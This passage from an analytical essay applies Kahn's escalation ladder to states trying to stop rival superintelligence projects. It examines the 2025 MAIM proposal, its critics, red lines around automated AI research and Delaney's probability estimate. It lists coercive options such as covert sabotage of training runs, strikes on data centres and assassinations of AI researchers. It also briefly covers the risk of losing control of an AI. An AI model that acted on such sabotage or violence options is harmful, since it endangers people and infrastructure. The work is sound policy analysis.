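# Escalation ladders for stopping rival AI projects

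## Kahn's escalation ladder and the vocabulary of coercion

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of measures, each more severe than the last, that parties to a conflict might take. Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned nuclear strategist, drew the best-known one in 1965 for crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Strategists have since used escalation ladders to consider what steps short of war a government could take, and in what order, if it believed a rival's artificial intelligence project endangered it. The government might fear that success would let the rival dominate everyone else, or that the rival might lose control of what it builds.

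The rival projects aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that roughly matches humans across most tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Developers make such systems through training runs, long computations that adjust a model's internal numbers to fit enormous quantities of data. "Compute" means both the chips that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. It is the easiest part of a project for an outsider to get at, because it depends on specialised chips that few companies can make and large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Algorithms and know-how are much harder to see or take away.

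Measures against such a project fall into four groups. Monitoring means learning what the rival is doing, through espionage, satellites, open sources or agreed inspection. Denial means withholding inputs such as chips, chipmaking tools or materials, without damaging anything. Covert sabotage damages or degrades the project while hiding the cause or who was responsible. Overt force is an unmistakable attack, either a destructive cyberattack or a kinetic strike, meaning a physical attack with missiles, bombs or drones. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 thesis, includes a ladder of roughly these kinds of measures. Kahn's own ladder gives some reason to doubt that the four groups rise in severity in the order listed here, though that order seems obvious.

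### Kahn's forty-four rungs

Kahn started out in weapons design at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, and later co-founded the Hudson Institute. According to the British magazine Prospect, his 1960 book still treated escalation as likely to run out of control. By the time he published *On Escalation* in 1965, the Cuban missile crisis had suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. His ladder, an attempt to write those steps down, has 44 rungs in seven units, with six thresholds between the units. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) lists all the rungs, and the table gives one from each unit.

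| Unit | Rungs | One of its rungs | Threshold above the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | 1: Ostensible crisis | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | 8: Harassing acts of violence | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | 12: Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | 21: Local nuclear war (exemplary) | Central sanctuary |
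| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | 28: Exemplary attacks against property | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | 34: Slow-motion counterforce war | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | 44: Spasm or insensate war | None |

"Central" refers to the superpowers' own homelands, and a "counterforce" attack is one on the enemy's weapons. On rung 1, one or both governments use the language of crisis without quite meaning it. On rung 12, soldiers die in large numbers, but neither side uses nuclear, chemical or bacteriological weapons. Rung 44 is the end of all control, after which "the decisionmakers and their staffs go home—if they still have homes," a line quoted in The New York Review of Books.

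Kahn described the ladder as a "scenario generator", a way of connecting a small Cold War quarrel to some kind of aftermath, and did not mean it as a forecast. In a passage that appears in Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings, he stressed that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and that nobody has to follow any of them. He thought of escalation as a competition in risk-taking. Either side could usually win by trying harder, provided the other did not do the same, so governments are held back chiefly by fear of the reply and much less by the drawbacks of the step itself. He also compared escalation to a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of options, to distinguish choosing another option on the same floor from moving to a different floor. Daniel Post of the US Naval War College gave Prospect an example from Ukraine: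 more Russian air sorties would hardly count as escalation, while a strike on NATO supply dumps outside the country would take the war to a new level.

Several of the rungs resemble measures against an AI project, but in an unexpected order. *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, an unofficial transcription on Baloogan Campaign Wiki, gives Kahn's descriptions. Rung 2 covers economic acts that are legal but unfriendly. Rung 8 covers harm done through clandestine or unattributed channels. Rung 19 is a "justifiable" attack, which might cripple an opponent's military capability but is limited enough to seem a reasonable response to provocation. Rung 20 is a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade, which Kahn called nonviolent coercion and ranked above the attack because it is prolonged. Economic pressure therefore appears both near the bottom of the ladder and just below nuclear war, with secret harm in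 between. The ladder does not include a rung for spying.

Kahn ranked steps by how near they brought two superpowers to nuclear war, and a worldwide blockade is a much larger measure than a ban on selling some kinds of chip. Still, a measure's severity depends on more than its type. Kahn listed eight factors that determine it, and those quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009) include the damage done, the scale of the effort and the threat the other side perceives.

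Reviewers saw early on that how well a ladder works also depends on who is using it. In *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, published in *The Harvard Crimson* in November 1965, Rosenblatt complained that Kahn left out who was fighting whom, where and why. He thought the model might suit a direct confrontation over Berlin or Cuba, but in Vietnam the United States was escalating in careful steps that the other side did not interpret as Washington intended. Kevin Tebbit, once the top civil servant at Britain's Ministry of Defence, told *Prospect* that he and his colleagues used to mock the ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon" because Britain lacked the forces for most of the steps. Kahn knew that the user mattered, and he also drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder, which differed from the American one.

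### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. One side can therefore escalate without knowing it. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the choice of weapon as a major escalation. A conflict can also become more violent without escalating. The American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, fought mostly by submarines, grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked Japan's economy, yet no single action changed the terms of the war.

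Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but does not see that it is crossing a line the opponent cares about. In 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea without expecting to bring China into the war. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, and did not realise that Washington had missed the signal. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid helped push Germany towards the Blitz.

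The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they can't prevent inadvertent escalation, because the government doesn't realize it is escalating. Its opponent has to explain which actions it would consider escalatory. Preventing accidents requires tight control of one's own forces. These remedies can also conflict. RAND points out that measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and that reassurance meant to prevent a misunderstanding may tempt an enemy to take more risks.

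Explaining why a government has drawn a line can mean pointing to a weakness. In the 1980s an American political scientist could warn that a conventional war in Europe might leave Soviet nuclear forces exposed to a first strike, but Soviet leaders could hardly have said so themselves. A government whose AI project depended on one or two data centres would face much the same problem.

RAND's analysts think the ladder is a misleading image if taken too seriously. People climb ladders deliberately, whereas governments sometimes stumble into escalation, and they usually find it easier to go further than to come back. The analysts prefer the image of a climber working down a treacherous mountainside. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked with Kahn at RAND, used a similar image in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He described two adversaries roped together on a curved slope that gets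 steeper towards a chasm, neither of them sure how far it is safe to go. For Schelling, this uncertainty was a means of pressure. A side that edges downwards is making what he called a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the other may back off to avoid going over with it.

War on the Rocks credits Kahn with introducing the term "escalation dominance". In 1965 he defined it as a capacity that gives a side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder", other things being equal. His last book on nuclear war, published in 1984 after his death, set a more demanding standard, that Soviet leaders must always prefer conciliation to continued conflict and escalation. Together, the two passages describe an advantage at some level of conflict, and at the levels above it, that leaves the other side better off conceding than escalating. RAND doubts that anyone often achieves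 this against a determined opponent.

### Firebreaks

A firebreak is a dividing line between rungs that both sides recognise and have reason not to cross. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official whom Kahn quotes, applied the word to the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons, a distinction "that both combatants can recognize and agree upon if they want to". A firebreak differs from a red line, which is conduct by the rival that would trigger a measure, such as starting a particular training run. A firebreak limits the means of response, for example by ruling out physical attack whatever the rival has started.

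Kahn accepted that war offers other recognisable limits, but he thought the nuclear line stronger than any of them, and he gave five reasons in a single sentence. They convert easily into a test for any line that someone might propose between measures against an AI project:

1. Is the line clear, so that both sides can tell whether an act has crossed it?
2. Has convention sanctified it, through a record of states respecting it?
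3. Does emotion back it, so that crossing it would horrify people as well as inconvenience them?
4. Does it lie low on the scale of violence, with much of the possible destruction still above it?
5. Is it easy to define and understand, in words that both sides would take the same way?

Kahn suggested that the last of the five might be the most important but did not otherwise weight them. The nuclear line did well on all five in 1965. Nuclear weapons had gone unused for twenty years, and more than half of his rungs lay above the line. It was still not perfect, however. RAND notes that during the Cold War people worried that one side might mistake a very powerful conventional explosive for a small nuclear one, and that a nuclear detonation in space, aimed at satellites, might not be seen as a clear breach.

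The fifth question has most to do with why enemies who have signed nothing, and may not even be talking, can keep to a limit. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time, and a great many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Each was looking for the answer the other person would expect. Two governments trying to keep a war limited have a similar problem, and they tend to converge on whatever stands out. Germany and the Western Allies held stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War and did not use it on each other's armies. Each side could follow a rule of "no gas" and expect the other to do the same, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, with no obvious place to stop.

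Limits of degree are weak for the same reason. A rule against setting a rival's project back by more than three months does not stand out the way a rule against physically attacking data centres does, because the attacker cannot be sure of the effect beforehand and the victim may dispute it afterwards.

New lines do appear, although Kahn did not discuss how. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a 2022 student prize essay by Lo, Ng and Lo, identifies four things that create or destroy the steps of a ladder: geography, capabilities, public statements and patterns of behaviour. Its best example is the Himalayan border between China and India, where agreements since 1996 have restricted firearms and soldiers have fought mostly unarmed or with improvised weapons, sometimes stones. That limit is easy to state and very low on the scale of violence. A line that only one side wants is less likely to last.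 After Pakistan-linked militants attacked India's parliament in 2001, India prepared for small punitive strikes, meant to stay below the level at which Pakistan could justify a nuclear reply. Pakistan then tested a short-range nuclear missile, which many observers read as an attempt to lower the nuclear threshold to cover such strikes.

Kahn also believed that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the threshold so much that it would no longer be a strong barrier in an intense dispute. He thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely to follow a second, third or later use than the first. In his view, states have no legislature to make new rules, so they change them through "a complex and unreliable systems-bargaining process", and they can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it.

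Kahn also set out the opposing argument, that using nuclear weapons purposefully and effectively to punish an aggressor might deter the next one, and that repetition would strengthen the lesson. But if fears about the arms race were sound, he wrote, an American decision to breach the nuclear threshold for mere convenience would be "extremely shortsighted and imprudent". Both arguments carry over to AI. A state that sabotages a dangerous project may hope to deter others, but it also makes the next act of sabotage, perhaps against its own laboratories, easier to justify.

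### Disabling and punishing

Most of Kahn's rungs are bargaining moves, in which one side inflicts or threatens pain until the other prefers to give way over Berlin or Cuba. He expected that even the first deliberate use of a nuclear weapon would probably serve to warn, punish or bargain more than to destroy the enemy's forces. In these cases the target is separate from the thing in dispute, but in a conflict over an AI project they are usually the same. A government that fears what a training run will produce can keep chips from the developer, secretly sabotage the run or destroy the data centre. Any of these, if it works, reduces the danger whether or not the rival changes its mind.

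RAND has a pair of terms for this. Escalation is instrumental when it improves a side's position directly, and suggestive when it sends a signal, such as a punishment for the last step or a warning of the next. Kahn's ladder does have instrumental rungs. Rung 34, for instance, is a campaign of weeks or months to hunt down submarines and dig up missiles. The difference is one of proportion, since most measures on an AI ladder are instrumental. (RAND also writes of "deterrence by denial", which means persuading an enemy that its effort will fail. That is broader than denial in the sense of withholding inputs.)

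Disabling a rival's project is attractive when the rival cares a great deal about it. RAND finds threats of punishment least reliable when the enemy has more at stake than the side making the threat, because such an enemy will endure more pain and may doubt that the threat is serious. A government convinced that AGI will decide its future would be such an enemy. Disabling its project doesn't require breaking its will, but does require finding and reaching the project, whereas a state that only wants to hurt a rival can choose from many kinds of targets.

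Aiming to disable a project rather than punish its owner also weakens the case for climbing slowly. A state that punishes has reason to hold back, because it bargains with the threat of further damage. Kahn supposed that a country striking first with nuclear weapons would want to spare enemy civilians partly "to preserve hostages". A state that wants to disable a project gains much less from restraint, since a half-measure leaves the project running and gives its owner reason to hide it, disperse it or guard it better. Judged on effect alone, it may be sensible to skip several rungs and do enough damage the first time. The victim, who cannot see the attacker's motives, may then mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war, which would be inadvertent escalation in RAND's sense.

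Punishment can stop when the rival concedes, but disabling a project without a concession leaves the rival free to start again. The attacker then has to keep watching, and if the project resumes, the attacker must either accept it or attack again. Kahn's warning about repeated crossings applies directly to that choice.

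## The 2025 ladder for sabotaging superintelligence projects

In their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an escalation ladder for stopping a rival's AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers will threaten to disable any project that looks likely to give a rival dominance, and that fear of this will hold all of them back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The acronym also serves as a verb meaning to sabotage or attack a project.

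### The five rungs

The ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres or their energy supplies. The top rung is broader hostilities, which extend the conflict to things the rival values that are unrelated to AI.

A state that climbs the whole ladder crosses four lines: from watching rival projects to damaging them, from secret attacks to open ones, from computer code to weapons, and from AI targets to other targets. Each line could serve as a firebreak, but at least two are weaker than they look.

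The line between spying on a project and damaging it can be hard to draw. A commenter on an early critique, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, defended the paper it criticizes by arguing that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack, because it shrinks the rival's lead. Copying a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, breaks nothing but may change the balance of power more than sabotage would.

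The other is the line between a strike on AI targets and general war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, notes that China seems unable to fire long-range missiles at the United States that Washington would know were non-nuclear, so a strike on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear attack while the missiles were in the air. Hendrycks hopes that nobody will resort to such strikes. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a Lawfare podcast interview, he called kinetic strikes "pretty needless", since an attacker could cut off a data centre's electricity instead.

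Chip export controls are missing from the ladder. The authors put them in a separate chapter on nonproliferation, which treats advanced chips much as governments treat the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Delaney also leaves them off his list of measures. In a footnote he groups them with sanctions and proxy wars as pressure not directly related to AI, which is odd because the controls ban the sale of AI chips.

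The omission of denial matters because export controls are the one measure on which governments already rely. Without denial, the ladder goes straight from spying to sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, asks why states have not yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. Denial reappears in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja. It lists fragile chip supply chains among the weaknesses of AI projects, and says that powerful states could block them for months or years.

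### Why the authors call MAIM the default

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that states will end up in this standoff whether or not anyone recommends it. If a country close to superintelligence keeps control of what it builds, it may acquire weapons that no one can counter, perhaps including a way around nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. A rival therefore sees a threat to its survival either way, and assurances of peaceful intent would do little to reassure it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their op-ed in TIME, begins from the American perspective, with a scenario in which Beijing is ahead of the American laboratories and close to superintelligence.

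They think the most plausible route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation builds the next. In Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks asked his interviewer to imagine OpenAI going from about 200 researchers to 100,000 artificial ones, each working at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months at the start of that process could become a very large lead in capability by the end.

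A rival needs the means to sabotage a project as well as a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and a great deal of money, and a developer that tried would fall behind its competitors.

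Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, doubt that the motive will be this strong. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and thought it could probably steal any model it badly wanted. They also expected governments to hesitate before risking war over a technology whose effects nobody can predict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake.

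That answer is convincing for the lower rungs but doesn't help much with the upper ones, where a head of government has to approve an attack on another nuclear power. Even a government that has prepared such an attack may be far from willing to carry it out. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by the RAND political scientist Mazarr, cites reports that Chinese experts still see the competition as gradual, with no moment of strategic defeat approaching. "Default" is therefore a forecast of what states will do once they believe that superintelligence is near and decisive, and most of the uncertainty is about whether they will believe this in time.

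### Measures to keep the standoff stable

To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states discuss the ladder in advance, so that a government that discovers sabotage in one of its data centres can tell a limited warning from the start of a war. It also recommends that developers build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the practice of targeting military bases rather than population centres. Attacking a power station that serves only a remote data centre would stop the training run, but if the station also served a city, the attack would cut power to hospitals and homes.

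Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might take as a drastic escalation. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he would not ask companies to fully secure themselves against a superpower's spies, because they would need many years to do it, would lose much of their workforce, and would make rivals more nervous. He preferred the model of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory.

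This is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation chapter, which asks developers to guard model weights against theft. Security would have to stop terrorists but still let in Chinese or American intelligence agencies. A well-funded criminal group's capabilities may fall between the two, and a developer can't easily choose which intruders its defences will keep out.

Inspections are a more ambitious alternative to leaving projects open to espionage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting these measures, though few governments would otherwise be quick to admit inspectors. Until then, states have to rely on espionage to monitor rival projects, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*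 (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

Some critics would instead protect AI infrastructure from attack. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and harden its own, and to commit formally not to attack China's. In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look to a more resilient AI ecosystem for safety. Both sides claim to have learned from the Cold War. Hendrycks concludes that rivals are safer when they are open to each other's inspection, while the RAND analysts conclude that rivals are safer when neither gains by striking first.

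### The missing red line

Critics have said much more about MAIM's red line than about the firebreaks between its rungs. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. They expect "salami slicing", in which the leading country advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a war. A series of such steps, such as a slightly larger training run and then a slightly more capable research assistant, could take it most of the way to superintelligence.

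In MIRI's critique, Abecassis argues that a red line must meet three conditions. The rival cannot reach its goal without crossing the line, the deterring state can see the crossing happen, and both understand in advance where the line lies. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this comes about as late as possible. Developers may legitimately use AI to write software autonomously, and that is only a short step from a decisive advantage, so the deterring state would need to be very well informed and very quick.

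Moving the line earlier, to the abilities that make a recursion possible, creates other difficulties. Models trained to program well tend to be good at AI research too, so the line would cover much ordinary commercial work. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be. They can also improve a model considerably after training, so one that was permitted when its training ended could cross the line months later. A foreign government would have to judge from outside whether a model had crossed the line or was about to.

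Abecassis also finds the case for inspections circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, and it needs inspections to do that. He suggests that the way to avoid this would be to threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which amounts to starting near the top of the ladder.

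Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't require a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive, but nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American grid. Laws also rely on vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect states to sharpen a vague line through continuing talks. If talks fail, the rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

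This is correct as a general claim about deterrence, and it shows that a bright line isn't required. Delaney, who had helped make the original criticism, later gave a supporting example. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone or jet would have to do before an ally shot it down, and Russia probably behaves more cautiously than it would if it knew nobody would shoot.

When a grid fails or a drone enters Polish airspace, however, the defending state knows that something has happened and can decide how seriously to take it, so ambiguity about the response does no harm. With AI, a state watching for a recursion may not know whether anything has happened, and it cannot wait for damage to settle the question because it aims to act beforehand. Ambiguity about where the line lies is tolerable and may even be useful, but uncertainty about whether a rival has crossed it leads states to attack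 harmless projects and leave dangerous ones alone.

An attacker will also find it hard to send a message through sabotage while hiding its role. Covert sabotage is the second step on the ladder, and if it is done well, the victim thinks the training run failed by itself. An engineer who blames a software bug learns nothing about China's red lines.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about where to draw the line. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centres, where satellites and trade records give other states some evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, although most projections they know of put months or years between the two. In that case, they say, inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins. This reply saves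 their framework but also changes it, because the version that works best depends on inspections that no rival has yet agreed to.

### What the rival loses by stopping

Even if the red line were perfectly clear, the threat might still fail. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the paper, gives one reason. The rival loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it.

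The objection can be stated algebraically. Let *V* be what success is worth to the rival, *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any further loss from pressing on under threat. Stopping is worth nothing, and pressing on is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *C*. If *C* is zero, pressing on is better whenever *p* is less than 1. Even if sabotage is 95 per cent certain to stop the project, the rival still has a 5 per cent chance of an enormous prize.

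The chance of stopping the project may also be well short of that. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects without ending them, since developers can restart a spoiled run from an earlier saved version and disconnect hardware before an attack spreads. In two tabletop exercises, where players act as governments and companies, he often saw the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other, which slowed both projects without stopping either. He had not yet seen a game in which even kinetic strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. If disabling the project isn't enough, the deterring state has to threaten wider punishment, which makes a limited arrangement much more dangerous.

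Hendrycks and Khoja respond mostly by raising *C*. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less money for research. Each act of sabotage also shows that the other side is willing to go further. They argue that if the rival still buries its data centres and refuses inspections, it will have confirmed its hostile intentions, and others could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't believe that a state that foresaw all this would press on regardless of the consequences.

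The argument about cost holds within limits. In the example, sabotage works 95 per cent of the time, so if success is worth 100 to the rival, any further cost above 5 makes stopping the better choice. If sabotage works only half the time, the further cost must exceed 50, and protective construction alone probably won't cost that much. The argument about intentions is weaker. Mazarr recommends hardening for a country that has promised not to attack anyone, so that nobody will be tempted to attack it. Satellite images of the construction would not distinguish his cautious state from Hendrycks's belligerent one.

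The reply briefly gives a better answer. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so that the rival turns to safer ones. A rival that gives up a recursion keeps its chips, its researchers and its commercial AI industry. Stopping therefore has some value *H*, and the rival continues only if (1 − *p*)*V* − *C* is greater than *H*. The claim that stopping is as bad for the rival as being sabotaged no longer holds. Delaney adds a second source of *H*. If China is worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own in exchange for the United States stopping. An American government that stops under such an agreement no longer has to fear losing the race.

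This answer conflicts with the best answer on red lines. A narrow line around recursion leaves the rival with most of its programme but is hard to monitor. An early line around chips and large data centres is much easier to monitor, but a rival that respects it gives up most of what sabotage would have destroyed. A mutual agreement eases this conflict because each side gets the other's restraint in return for its own, an exchange that a government acting alone with spies and saboteurs cannot offer.

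Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better fits a bid for total dominance, and that threatening to stop such a bid is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards their view, and argue that mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other even after being attacked, would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well shift, but it has to do so before the first serious attack, because training an AI model is currently legal and a country whose data centre is blown up will call the attack an unprovoked act of war.

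### Preemption without retaliation

The name MAIM invites comparison with MAD, and much of the criticism points out how poorly the two match. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find none of them clearly present in the AI case. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project before it becomes dangerous. The state therefore doesn't need an arsenal that can survive an attack, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They say the comparison with MAD was a teaching aid and that American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel.

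The reply answers some of the seven points and leaves others standing.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | In the AI case, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Does preemption still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | Yes, at least roughly |
| Visible warning | Missing: rivals may hide projects or misjudge what they can do | Yes |
| Attribution of attacks | Missing | No, except to send a message |
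| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | No |
| Near-certain effect | Unclear: owners can rebuild data centres or move training | Yes |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear | No: the danger of losing control is a reason to preempt |
| A shared understanding of the rules | Missing so far | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about retaliation and mostly right about attribution. But four of the seven features matter as much for preemption as for MAD, and near-certain effect may matter more for preemption. A state that relies on preemption has to find the project, judge it correctly and succeed in stopping it, perhaps repeatedly.

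Dropping the comparison with nuclear deterrence also weakens the case for MAIM, because the long record of nuclear peace was the best reason to think that mutual threats could keep rivals stable. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of that peace, which held because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side is always ready to strike first. In their 2025 commentary, he and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government studying the other's laboratories in near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that misjudgement and panic come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, since states may well fear each other's projects anyway, but a government can still choose whether to respond with standing plans for attack or with a pledge not to attack.

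The victim of a maiming attack can also retaliate. The 2018 US nuclear posture review declared that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and Wildeford and Delaney see this as a reason for China not to attack American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If the threat has protected the power grid, it may also protect a large AI project, especially one that the attacker would stop by cutting its electricity. The reply does not address this, which is probably the most serious gap in the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American policy based on such threats, in which the US would promise massive retaliation for any attack on AI infrastructure, harden that infrastructure, and keep rivals guessing about how far the work has got. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without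 agreed ladders and red lines.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's December 2025 essay is the most systematic attempt to put a number on all this. He supposes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the maiming, and he ranks six things that China might do, from least to most severe:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. Unattributed sabotage of data centres
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
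4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States

Delaney thinks each step on his list is much less likely than the one before. The list omits espionage and divides the vague top rung of the 2025 ladder into specific nuclear acts. It also orders the lowest rungs differently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put secret sabotage below open cyberattacks, so for them the important change is from secrecy to openness. Delaney ranks cyberattacks lowest and puts unattributed sabotage, which for him includes blowing up a data centre, one step higher, so his scale follows physical violence more than openness. If writers sympathetic to the same idea disagree about which act is worse, Beijing and Washington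 may too, and such a disagreement can lead to inadvertent escalation.

Delaney's estimate has three parts. The first is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Disempowerment here means the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. The main reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving weapons would be enough to deter.

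Given that expectation, Delaney sees a 60 per cent chance that China will attack and delay American development by at least six months. Survival is a powerful motive, but China may fear the American response or trust its ability to copy American advances quickly. Given both the expectation and such an attack, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but hawks may call any concession weakness, and Washington has seen many Chinese "final warnings" come to nothing.

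Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney presents this as the chance that the whole dynamic will slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, it is the chance that Chinese attacks will cause a six-month delay and that the United States will then give way. The second step already includes the delay, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that the attacks will cause one.

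Changing one input at a time moves the result a fair amount:

| Input changed | Lowered by 20 points | Delaney's figure | Raised by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment (70%) | 18% | 25% | 32% |
| China attacks and causes the delay (60%) | 17% | 25% | 34% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 17% | 25% | 34% |

No single adjustment of that size raises the result to 50 per cent. Raising all three by 20 points gives 58 per cent and lowering all three by the same amount gives 8 per cent, so someone who shares Delaney's reasoning but is slightly more or less confident throughout could reach almost any conclusion from unlikely to probable.

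Delaney says he takes the premises as "largely independent". He doesn't need that assumption if his second and third figures are conditional, as he states, because multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities gives the exact joint probability however closely the events are linked. The assumption matters only if he estimated each figure by considering its premise alone. In that case, the three figures by themselves would be consistent with any joint probability from zero to 60 per cent.

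He remarks that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, which is a reason to suspect a link. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington would yield, and that China can partly tell whether it would. China launches an effective attack 80 per cent of the time when Washington would yield and 30 per cent of the time when it would not. The overall chance of an effective attack is still 60 per cent, but Washington would now yield to 80 per cent of those attacks, so the final figure rises from 25 to about 34 per cent. It is just as easy to imagine a link in the other direction. Whatever convinces Beijing that superintelligence is worth a war may also convince Washington, and then China would attack in the cases where the United States is least willing to stop.

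The multiplication also leaves out the outcome that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want, in which the threat works and no attack happens. Delaney notes that the United States might choose not to race openly if it expected to be attacked and then give in, and his formal conclusion covers "threats and/or actions". But his second premise counts only attacks that cause a delay, so deterrence that worked perfectly would add nothing to the 25 per cent.

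## Monitoring: the United States and China's bomb, 1960–1964

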